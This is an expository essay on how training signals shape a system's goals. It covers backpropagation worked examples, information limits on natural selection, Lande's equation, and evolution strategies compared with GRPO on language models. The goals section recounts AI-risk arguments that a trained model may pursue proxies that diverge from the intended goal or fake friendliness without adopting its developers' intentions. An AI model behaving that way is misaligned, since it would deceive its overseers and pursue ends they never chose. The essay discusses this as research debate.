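# Backpropagation, natural selection and synaptic learning: how the training signal bears on a system's goals

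## Credit assignment and the argument from evolution

Backpropagation is the algorithm that works out how each adjustable number in a neural network should change during training. A neural network is a large arithmetic formula that takes in numbers encoding a sentence or an image, passes them through layers of multiplications and simple functions, and produces a prediction or an answer. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. At each training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

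Other learning processes use different signals. Natural selection changes a species' genes only through differences in how many offspring its members leave. Brains learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a synapse can respond only to signals that physically reach it. Writers on AI risk compare these processes because they disagree about how closely training can determine an AI system's goals, and because evolution has already produced humans, who have elaborate goals of their own.

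All of these processes face the problem of credit assignment, which is how to use the performance of the whole system to determine which parts should change and in which direction. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a review of learning methods that borrow from neuroscience, illustrates the problem with chess, where a player wants to know which moves contributed most to a win or a loss. Someone who loses after forty moves can't tell from the result alone that the blunder was on move 23. The same question applies to the weights in a network.

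The intermediate units of a network are hard to train because training data specify the correct output but not the correct values for the units between input and output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that backpropagation could train these units. In one demonstration, their network had to report whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so the network needs intermediate units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it had learned the task with two such units, although nobody had specified what either should detect. Each unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on either side of the centre, so that a symmetrical pattern cancelled out. The 1986 paper made the method famous, though *Automatic differentiation in machine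 learning* (2015), a survey of ways to compute derivatives by program, notes that researchers often credit Linnainmaa's work of 1970 with the first published description.

### Backpropagation with two weights

A network with one input, one intermediate unit and one output is enough to show the method:

y = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and the target output is 2. The loss is L = ½(y − 2)², the half squared error that Rumelhart and colleagues used.

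In the forward pass, w₁ · x = 2, which relu leaves unchanged, so the intermediate value h is 2. The output is then y = 0.5 × 2 = 1. This is 1 below the target, so the loss is 0.5.

The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input. At each stage it computes how fast the loss would change if the quantity at that stage changed, using the chain rule of calculus:

- For the output, ∂L/∂y = y − 2 = −1. Raising y would lower the loss.
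- For w₂, which multiplies h, ∂L/∂w₂ = −1 × h = −1 × 2 = −2.
- For the intermediate value h, which w₂ multiplies, ∂L/∂h = −1 × w₂ = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
- For w₁, ∂L/∂w₁ = −0.5 × 1 × x = −0.5. The 1 is the slope of relu, which is passing its input through unchanged.

The gradient is −0.5 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. Both calculations reuse the −1 from the output. In a network with a hundred layers, the same reuse happens at every layer, which makes the algorithm efficient.

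Gradient descent then moves each weight opposite to its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and w₁ rises by 0.05 to 2.05. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. The weight w₂ moves four times as far as w₁ because, at these values, a change in w₂ has four times the effect on the output.

### Knowing only that the loss went up or down

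Now suppose that the learner changes the weights and sees only whether the loss rose or fell. It raises w₁ by 0.1 and lowers w₂ by 0.02. The output rises from 1 to 1.008 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.492. A rule that keeps any change that lowers the loss will keep both changes, even though lowering w₂ was a mistake, because the learner gets only one bit of information about the two changes together.

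*Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021), a review of how brain wiring might help learning, compares this situation to practising a tennis serve with a coach who gives each serve a mark out of ten. The mark is a scalar signal, a single number shared by everything that produced the outcome, so the player has to guess whether to hit harder or keep their head up. Separate feedback on the swing and the head would be a vector signal, which can carry different instructions for different parts of the system.

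A learner can still estimate the gradient from scalar measurements by changing one weight at a time, a method *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* calls the "twiddle" algorithm. In the two-weight network, raising w₁ alone by 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.49501, a slope of about −0.499. Raising w₂ alone by 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.4802, a slope of −1.98. These estimates are close to the true values, but they took three runs of the network, one with the original weights and one for each change. A network with P parameters needs P + 1 runs, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out, so a model with a hundred billion parameters would need about a hundred billion runs to take a single step.

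Changing every weight at once takes less computation but gives a less precise estimate of the gradient. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, tested a method of this kind. It picks a random direction in which to move all the weights, computes the exact slope of the loss along that direction in one forward run, and multiplies the direction by the slope to estimate the gradient. In the example, the true gradient is −0.5 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. The direction that raises both weights equally has a slope of −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, so the estimate is −2.5 for each weight, which is five times the true value for w₁. The direction that raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount has a slope of −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the estimate is 1.5 for w₁, which has the wrong sign, and −1.5 for w₂. The average of the two estimates is exactly the true gradient. Baydin and colleagues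 prove that such estimates are right on average for any number of weights, provided that the components of the random direction are independent, with mean zero and variance one.

Gradient estimates that are right on average are of limited use if each one is poor. Raman and O'Leary analyse a rule that randomly changes all N synapses, then keeps or reverses the change according to its effect on performance. The expected alignment between such a change and the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Their formula gives about 0.0008 for a million synapses, where 1 is perfect alignment.

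### What a backward pass costs

The two-weight network also shows roughly how much computation the full gradient takes. Leaving aside relu and the loss, the forward pass took two multiplications, w₁ · x and w₂ · h. The backward pass took three. The layer with w₂ needed one for its own gradient and another to carry the signal down to h, while the layer with w₁ needed only one for its gradient because it has no layer below it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing for AI, gives the same ratios for networks in general, with the backward pass taking as much computation as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as much in every other layer.

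The first layer of a deep network accounts for little of the computation, so a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights language model for code, counts 2N operations forward and 4N backward for a layer with N weights, or 6N in total. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations for each matrix product in a transformer, the standard design for language models. It also gets 6N for each token (a word or piece of a word), leaving out the attention products and the output layer.

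This efficiency is not limited to neural networks. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) describes a "cheap gradient principle", which says that computing a function's gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, however many parameters it has. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* puts the constant below six and typically between two and three. It also reports a test on a physics formula with 50 variables, where the backward method took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula and nudging the variables took 28.63 times as long. Baydin and colleagues give a range of five to ten for programs in practice, and warn that it depends heavily on the program. On any of these figures, one backward pass is far faster than a billion separate nudges.

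Backpropagation has to keep values from the forward pass in memory, such as h = 2 in the example, because the backward pass reuses them. It also needed the current value of w₂ to correct w₁. A computer can look that value up, but a synapse has no obvious way to detect the strength of a synapse further along the chain. Rumelhart and colleagues themselves wrote that their procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains".

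### In what sense the gradient is exact

Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, up to rounding error. In the example it gives −0.5 and −2, where nudging gave −0.499 and −1.98. But the gradient is only the slope of the loss at the current weights, on the current batch of data.

If the loss fell in a straight line, a step of 0.1 would have cut it by 0.1 × (0.5² + 2²) = 0.425, to 0.075. It fell only to 0.16 because the slope changes as the weights move. This is one reason to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

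The gradient also depends on the batch. Baydin and colleagues note that in ordinary training the function being minimised changes at every step, because each step uses a different batch. Suppose the next batch pairs the same input with a target of 0.5. At the original weights, its gradient would be 0.25 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, which is as exact as the first gradient but points the opposite way. Over many steps, such conflicts average out to roughly the slope for the whole dataset. Inputs that appear in no batch contribute nothing to that average. A gradient can also be exactly zero when the output is badly wrong. With w₁ = −2, for example, relu outputs zero, the loss is 2, and neither weight receives a correction.

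The loss itself is a formula that somebody wrote down, and it may contain a mistake. Suppose the designer wants an output of 2 but types 3 as the target. The gradient is now −1 for w₁ and −4 for w₂, again exact, and one step brings the output to 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89. That is closer to the intended 2 than the step computed from the correct target. Only later steps carry the output past 2 and towards 3. The typing error doesn't show in the arithmetic, and the early results look right.

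### Bandwidth, precision and the thing measured

Any training signal has three distinct properties: its bandwidth, its precision and what it measures. Bandwidth is how much information about what to change the learner receives per step, episode or generation. Precision is how closely an update's direction matches the true gradient of the measured objective. The signal may measure error on a batch of text, a human rater's approval or the number of surviving offspring.

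A training signal's bandwidth, its precision and what it measures can vary separately. A coach who comments on every joint in a player's body but is usually wrong gives a signal with high bandwidth and low precision. A learner that gets only a single number from each run can still compute a precise update by averaging over thousands of random directions, if it can do enough runs. Mistyping the target changes what the signal measures but not its bandwidth or precision. So anyone who argues that the detail in a gradient gives control over what an AI system pursues still has to explain why the measured quantity, on the data used, picks out the intended goal.

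### Goals, and the precedent of evolution

From here on, a "goal" means a tendency to steer towards some outcome across many situations, including ones that did not arise in training. This definition is about behaviour. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, writes of AI systems "caring about outcomes" in much this sense in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, and makes no claim about the machinery inside. Most of the difficulty lies in the new situations, and even the two-weight network partly shows why. If it is trained until it returns 2 for an input of 1, it will return 6 for an input of 3. The designer may have wanted it to double its input or to return 2 every time. The loss on the training example is zero in either case, so the form of the network determined its output for 3.

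The argument from evolution takes natural selection as a precedent for training. Selection favoured genes only for their effect on fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. It produced people who want food, sex, affection and status, and who use contraception knowing that it reduces their number of descendants. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist observes that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivation, and that parental love tracks fitness much less well in industrial society than it did among our ancestors. Training an AI system on some criterion may likewise produce a system that pursues things which accompanied the criterion in training but no longer do so later. The optimist replies that selection never acted on fitness in the abstract but on mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease, which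 people do care about. That reply weakens the claim that human motives are nothing like what evolution selected for, but contraception is still good evidence that the two can diverge. It is a single case from a very different process, so it is weak evidence of how often to expect such divergence.

Optimists and pessimists agree that gradient descent receives far more information than natural selection, which gains only a little per generation, but they draw opposite conclusions. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that human desires turned out haphazard because fitness is a sparse signal that left the details to accident, whereas developers can supply as much supervision as they like and so constrain the result tightly. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that training adjusts each weight on each example, without waiting for a lucky mutation, and that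 developers choose what to reward, though it concedes that a model that understands its developers' intentions may not adopt them. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead compares training with learning within a lifetime. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the pessimistic conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the narrowness of the genome helped make people honest and friendly, because a few genes could build a real friend more easily than they could encode a complete guide to faking friendship. Gradient descent, they say, has room for vast numbers of separate patterns and so depends much less on that shortcut. The two sides disagree about whether the extra information determines the goal itself or only the behaviour that training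 measures.

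## How much information natural selection can pass on

Optimists and pessimists in this debate both assume that natural selection adds little information to a species' genes in each generation. The usual argument counts offspring. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average two of the 16 will reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings. One bit is the information needed to rule out half of the possibilities, so *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) counts this as three bits of selection. Among mammals the fittest don't always survive, and Yudkowsky put the mammalian figure at roughly one bit per generation. That is the total for all the genes under selection, across the whole population.

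### Kimura's and Worden's limits

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had published a similar limit decades earlier, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). By his measure, a set of genes holds more information the less likely it is to arise by chance. He concluded that this information grows in proportion to the "substitutional load", the fitness that a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. Carriers of the old version must leave fewer descendants than carriers of the new one, and the load is limited because a species can produce only so many surplus young. Kimura took the load to be 0.199 in natural-logarithm units, which is about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained on the order of 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago.

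In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, Worden counts only information that shows in an animal's body or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and many generations later every member has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. It also gains a bit if its range of weights narrows from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-run gain is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is three bits for 16 offspring and one bit for four. He concedes that his 1995 proof was not rigorous.

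Yudkowsky extended the argument to mutation. Mammals miscopy roughly one DNA letter in 10⁸ per generation, and he reasoned that each harmful mutation must eventually take one death to remove, so one bit of selection could protect only about 10⁸ letters. He wrote a simulation to check this, but it gave a different answer. He withdrew the calculation in an addendum, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky says the calculation probably failed because, even if every mutation takes a death to remove, one death can remove many mutations, since the animals that die tend to carry more than their share.

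### MacKay's square root

The physicist David MacKay had described the same effect in 1999, using a model that Worden explains and criticizes in a postscript. In this model, each animal has a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies before breeding.

Suppose a genome has G = 10,000 bits, each set at random. The average animal has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of √G/2 = 50. If only the better half of the population survives, the survivors average 5,040 good bits, because the upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. When they mate, recombination (the shuffling together of two parents' genes) gives offspring that vary almost as much as the previous generation, and the next cull adds about 40 more good bits. MacKay concluded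 that a population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation this way. Without recombination, new variety comes only from mutation, and the gain is at most roughly one bit per generation. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, Worden's round figure for humans, √G is 10,000.

Worden objects that a count of good bits is not a proper measure of information. The computer scientist Chris Watkins had already proposed a stricter measure in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). He imagines a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by choosing which fruit flies breed in her cell. After many generations she releases the flies, and her friend Bob catches one and reads its genome. The information that selection has put into the flies is what Bob can learn from that one genome about the rule Alice used. In a model close to MacKay's, where each of L bits matches Alice's target with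 probability p, the genome carries at least L(1 − h(p)) bits of information, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

By this formula, going from 5,000 to 5,040 good bits adds only about half a bit of information, because Bob could barely tell such a genome from a random one. But once the average animal has 7,500 good bits, another cull adds about 35 good bits and 55 bits of information. MacKay's square-root result therefore still holds under the stricter definition, at least for a population already well away from random.

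Watkins also worked out how much information selection can maintain against mutation. With recombination, a long genome and a large enough population, the amount scales as 1/u², where u is the mutation rate per bit. An asexual population of size N can maintain only on the order of (log N)/u. At a mutation rate of one in 1,000, the recombination formula gives about 115,000 bits, spread thinly over a very long genome. A short genome that selection keeps free of errors can hold at most 693 bits. The programmer Wei Dai had earlier found the same inverse-square pattern when he rewrote Yudkowsky's simulation.

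### Worden's reply

Worden mainly objects to the assumption that fitness is a sum. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds correctly, and nobody can improve the fold by changing DNA letters one at a time without regard to the others. The Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions by which cells release energy, needs every one of its enzymes. In such cases fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

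He illustrates the slow rate with a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in 10¹², so he splits the change into ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance. With a 2% advantage per generation, its descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population, and only then can the next stage begin. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, so selection passes on 0.03 bits per generation.

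Multiplying fitness effects instead of adding them is not enough to justify the slow limit. If every good variant multiplies fitness by 1.01, the animals with the most good variants are still the fittest, so culling the lower half removes the same animals as in MacKay's model. Worden's objection holds where one faulty part ruins the whole, or where a variant helps only in combination with others. His arithmetic also depends on the stages coming one after another. That may be right for a sense organ, but ten independently useful improvements could all spread during the same 130 generations, because recombination brings them together in the same animals. Many small, separate genetic effects are common in real species, so MacKay's assumption is a fair approximation for some traits, though a bad one for others.

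### A bound for any kind of fitness

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't require fitness to be additive. They define genetic information by comparing evolution with and without selection. Imagine rerunning a population's history many times under identical conditions. Mutation and genetic drift (the luck of which animals happen to breed) make every run different. If selection ensures that a site in the DNA has the same letter in every run, when any of the four would otherwise be equally likely, the site holds two bits. If the four letters remain equally likely, it holds none. In general, the information is

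D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)]

where u runs over the possible outcomes, ψ(u) is the probability of an outcome with selection and φ(u) its probability without. For a site with two variants, where selection raises the chance of finding the better one from 50% to 67%, D is about 0.085 bits.

The outcome u can be the make-up of the whole population, a genome drawn from it, or an animal's observable traits. The information about traits can't exceed the information in the genome, which can't exceed the information in the population. A limit on the population therefore limits all three, and the limit is

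ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

Here ΔD is the gain in one generation, N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection helps to choose for each offspring, which is one in asexual species and two in sexual ones. C measures how much fitness varies and equals Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g, where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g and w_g is that genotype's fitness divided by the population's average fitness. The brackets around C mean its expected value.

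If half the population has 20% more offspring than average and the other half has 20% fewer, then C = 0.5 × 1.2 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × log₂ 0.8, which is about 0.03 bits. With 10,000 animals reproducing sexually, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations this would come to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's storage capacity. Hledík and colleagues give this figure but add that such a gain is unlikely to have happened. The older reasoning capped the gain at C, which is only 0.03 bits per generation for the same population.

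The factor of N appears because C measures the bias in choosing a single parent, and a sexual population of 10,000 involves 20,000 such choices in each generation. Phil Goetz makes a similar point in an online comment. Learning which of two existing groups is fitter provides one bit, but learning how n animals divide into a fitter and a less fit half provides about n bits. For example, eight animals can be divided in 70 ways, so learning the division provides 6.1 bits.

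Much of that information never reaches the genes of later generations, and the loss is greater when selection is strong. Consider a new variant carried by one member of an asexual population of 100. Through random drift alone, it would eventually take over with probability 1%. To make its takeover certain, selection would have to stop every other member from reproducing. By the formula for D, this gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and the cost C is also 6.6. If selection only raises the chance of takeover to 2%, the gain is 0.0056 bits, but the cost can be about a hundred times smaller than the gain. Most of the effect of strong selection is to make the variant spread faster, which adds no information because only the final outcome counts. Kimura and Worden reached stricter limits because they left drift out of their calculations. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*,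 explains in an appendix how drift breaks Worden's 1995 bound. Worden's postscript appeared a month after the general bound and doesn't discuss that bound.

Weak selection on many sites also maintains the most information for a given amount of selection. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, where each good variant raised fitness by 1%. Each site was poorly determined, with about 0.088 bits, but together the sites held 88 bits about the trait they controlled. Maintaining this information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation, or about 71,000 bits maintained per bit of selection each generation. At the same mutation rate, strong selection on single sites would maintain about 1,400.

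### How firm the numbers are

These figures are all upper limits, and real populations may gain far less information. Selection that reverses direction undoes earlier gains, and in a population that has stopped adapting, selection only removes new mutations. The total can fall further when genes interact, or when they sit close together on a chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. Hledík and colleagues write that more work is needed to determine how much information a real organism's genome contains. Biologists also haven't agreed on how to define this information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure but offers only a prima facie case for it.

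The estimate of one bit per generation is a poor basis for an argument about AI, because it comes from models that leave out drift or the benefits of recombination. It may still be roughly right for complex organs whose parts depend on one another.

On every estimate, selection passes on nothing if all animals have the same expected number of offspring, however much their genes differ. Each animal contributes a single number, its count of offspring, which reflects its whole genome at once. Even the 600 bits in the example are only a ten-millionth of the genome's storage capacity, so filling a large part of it takes a great many generations. Backpropagation gives a separate value for each of perhaps a hundred billion weights after one backward pass. Those values are not bits in Hledík's sense, since many are correlated or noisy. Nobody can give an exact ratio between the two processes, but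 backpropagation clearly has the higher bandwidth on every estimate.

### Lande's equation and the direction of change

A signal with low bandwidth can still point in a good direction. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande described how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, such as weight and running speed. The selection gradient β shows how fast the logarithm of average fitness would rise if the average of one trait rose and the others stayed the same, with one entry for each trait. G is a table of heritable variation, with the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

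No animal has to compute this gradient. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives the equation from the fact that, if offspring resemble their parents on average, the change in a trait's mean equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. When fitness is roughly a straight-line function of the trait across the population, that covariance is the slope of fitness multiplied by the trait's variance. Animals that differ slightly from one another thus act as test points around the average, and the more successful ones shift the average towards their own traits. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that many learning algorithms have the same form, a slope multiplied by a table that rescales each direction.

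LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the equation for two traits as R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂ and R₂ = V₂β₂ + V₁₂β₁, where R is the change in each trait, V₁ and V₂ are the genetic variances and V₁₂ is the covariance. Suppose selection favours both heavier animals (β₁ = 0.1) and faster ones (β₂ = 0.3), but genes that add weight tend to reduce speed. With V₁ = 0.4, V₂ = 0.1 and V₁₂ = −0.15, speed rises by 0.015 and weight falls by 0.005, even though extra weight is an advantage in itself. Average fitness still rises, but the traits don't change in the direction that would increase it most steeply.

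The two-weight network of the previous section shows how this differs from backpropagation. A gradient step of size 0.1 raised w₁ by 0.05 and w₂ by 0.2, and cut the loss from 0.5 to about 0.16. Suppose instead that a population of such networks reproduces according to loss, with fitness falling exponentially as the loss rises. Their values of w₁ have a variance of 0.1 around an average of 2, but all of them have w₂ = 0.5. To a first approximation, selection raises the average w₁ by 0.05, as before, and leaves w₂ unchanged. A network with the new average weights has a loss of about 0.475. Although the loss falls more steeply with w₂ than with w₁, selection can't change w₂ until a mutation makes some of the networks differ in it.

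Population size also limits the directions in which selection can shift the population's average in one generation. The shift is a weighted sum of individuals' differences from that average, so a population of 10,000 can move in at most 9,999 independent directions. Recombination and mutation supply new directions in the next generation. A gradient, by contrast, can have a component along every weight at every step.

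However, selection can partly account for curvature, which plain gradient descent ignores. According to *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019), if traits follow a bell curve and selection continues without new mutation, variation shrinks fastest in the directions where fitness curves most sharply. The population's total movement then approaches a step of Newton's method, which uses both slope and curvature to find an optimum.

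Field studies support the importance of existing variation. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, a study of eucalyptus trees, reports Dolph Schluter's finding that stickleback populations tend to diverge at first in the direction where they have most genetic variation, which may not be the direction that would increase fitness most. This restriction may matter less over longer periods. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* uses typical estimates of heritable variation and selection strength to calculate that a trait would double in 770 generations if both stayed constant. They seldom do, and the equation's predictions are often wrong. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that heritable traits under selection in the wild often don't change, or change in the opposite direction from the one predicted,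 because they are genetically or environmentally linked to traits that nobody measured. Artificial evolution strategies don't depend on inherited variation, because they randomly perturb every weight afresh at each step.

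## Random perturbation and gradients compared on the same language model

Evolution strategies (ES) train a network by making random changes to all its weights, scoring each changed version, and averaging the changes, weighted by their scores. As in natural selection, each version gets a single score that reflects everything about it. But ES can train the same language model as backpropagation, on the same problems and for the same reward, so researchers can compare the two kinds of signal directly.

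Ingo Rechenberg's original version of evolution strategies (ES), from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Later versions used every offspring. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used ES to train deep networks on games and control tasks, with results comparable to reinforcement learning, which also trains from rewards. These networks had at most a few million weights, and many researchers assumed that ES would fail on much larger ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 offspring per step.

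### The algorithm

Their version of ES repeats these steps:

1. Take the current model, the parent, whose weights θ are a list of d numbers.
2. Make N offspring. For offspring i, draw one random number per weight from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, and call the list εᵢ. The offspring's weights are θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes.
3. Run every offspring on the same problems and record its average reward, Rᵢ.
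4. Standardise the rewards: subtract the average reward of the offspring and divide by the standard deviation, to get Zᵢ.
5. Change the parent's weights by Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size. Discard the offspring and start again.

Offspring with above-average rewards pull the parent towards their own changes, and offspring with below-average rewards push it away from theirs.

In the two-weight network of the first section, the reward is the loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient is 0.5 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. Suppose one offspring has both weights raised by a small σ, and another has w₁ raised and w₂ lowered by σ. Their rewards change by about 2.5σ and −1.5σ, which gives standardised scores of +1 and −1. The update is α times half the difference between the two perturbations, measured in units of σ. It raises w₂ by α and leaves w₁ unchanged. Backpropagation would also have raised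 w₁, by a quarter as much as w₂, but these two offspring provide no information about w₁ because both had it raised.

### Signal and noise

With billions of weights and 30 offspring, almost all of the movement is noise. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much. Suppose the reward is linear near the parent. It rises at a rate ‖g‖ in the direction of the gradient, ĝ, and doesn't change in any direction at right angles to ĝ. Each perturbation then splits into two parts:

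εᵢ = uᵢĝ + εᵢ⊥

Here uᵢ is a random number with mean zero and variance one, and εᵢ⊥ is the part of the perturbation at right angles to the gradient. Only uᵢ affects the reward, which is R(θ) + σ‖g‖uᵢ. Across many offspring, the average reward is R(θ) and the standard deviation is σ‖g‖. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives Zᵢ = uᵢ, so the standardised reward measures how far each offspring moved along the gradient.

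The update along the gradient is (α/N) Σ uᵢ². Since uᵢ² averages one, this comes to α. The update across the gradient is (α/N) Σ uᵢεᵢ⊥. Each term in that sum has an expected squared length of d − 1, and because the terms point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add. The typical length of the total is therefore

α · √((d − 1)/N)

For a model with d = 4 billion weights and N = 30 offspring, √(d/N) is about 11,500. So for every unit that ES moves the weights along the gradient, it moves them about 11,500 units sideways. Making the two distances equal would take about four billion offspring. These figures are the best case, because random error in measuring the reward shortens the part of the update along the gradient but not the sideways part.

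Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, use a different derivation to show the same dependence on the number of weights and the population size. For a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 independent perturbations, their formula gives a typical error of about 750 times the length of the gradient.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude from this geometry in *HYPER-ES* that applying ES directly to billions of weights is ineffective and unstable. They prove that with any practical population, every random perturbation is almost at right angles to the useful direction. Their method finds promising directions with short gradient-based runs, then uses ES only to decide how to combine them, which reduces the search to 960 numbers for a model with half a billion weights. The lemma is sound, but it doesn't show that direct ES must fail, because it doesn't establish how much harm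 the sideways movement does.

### Progress when every offspring is worse

On a perfectly linear reward, sideways movement does no harm at all. It costs something only where the reward curves downwards. Leaving out smaller terms, Dailey and colleagues give the expected change in reward from one step as

αρ‖g‖ − (α²/2N) · tr(Q)

The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient, where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the signal left after measurement error and curvature. The second term is a penalty, in which tr(Q) is the curvature summed over all d directions. The penalty can be small because most directions may be nearly flat, so that changing the weights along them hardly affects the reward, and because averaging over N offspring divides it by N. Once the penalty is negligible, further offspring add little. In tests on a language model learning Sudoku, the improvement per step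 levelled off at about 30 offspring.

The same study found that ES can improve a model even when almost no offspring perform better than their parent. Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, on 800 small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps. Many offspring beat the parent at first. Partway through, the share that did fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and with a small image classifier that started from random weights.

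This is possible because random perturbations in billions of dimensions all have almost exactly the same length. Curvature therefore lowers every offspring's reward by roughly the same amount, and standardising the rewards removes whatever they have in common. The remaining differences still show which directions are better. The parent then takes a much shorter step than its offspring did. With the settings in the Sudoku run, the step is about 11 times shorter, so curvature lowers the parent's reward by about 120 times less.

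Several tests support this explanation. The researchers tried 300 directions at different distances from the parent, and those that did relatively well at a large distance also tended to do well at a small one. Smaller perturbations produced more offspring that beat the parent, but learning was slower because small-scale irregularities in the reward obscured the differences between directions. Moving the parent along only the best of the 30 offspring's perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal update, worked less well than averaging all of them.

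Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models needed smaller populations on school mathematics problems, the reverse of what the noise formula alone would suggest. After 300 steps, a model with half a billion weights earned an average reward of 0.494 with 16 offspring and 0.529 with 64, while a model with three billion weights earned 0.900 and 0.903. The researchers suggest that larger pretrained models contain more sets of weights through which a perturbation can help.

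### Similar accuracy, very different weights

The most detailed comparison with gradients is Hoy, Wang and Pan's *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, using either ES or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each question, then uses backpropagation to make answers with above-average rewards for that group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. For both methods, the reward was one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. This reward carries little information about which words were at fault, a limit the next section discusses.

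The four tasks were Countdown, mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Each had only 200 training problems. The table gives the percentage of other problems of the same kind that the model answered correctly after training on one task alone.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
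| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES did about as well as GRPO but used more computation. Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of ES took 3.7 times as much as GRPO, and 300 steps took 11 times as much.

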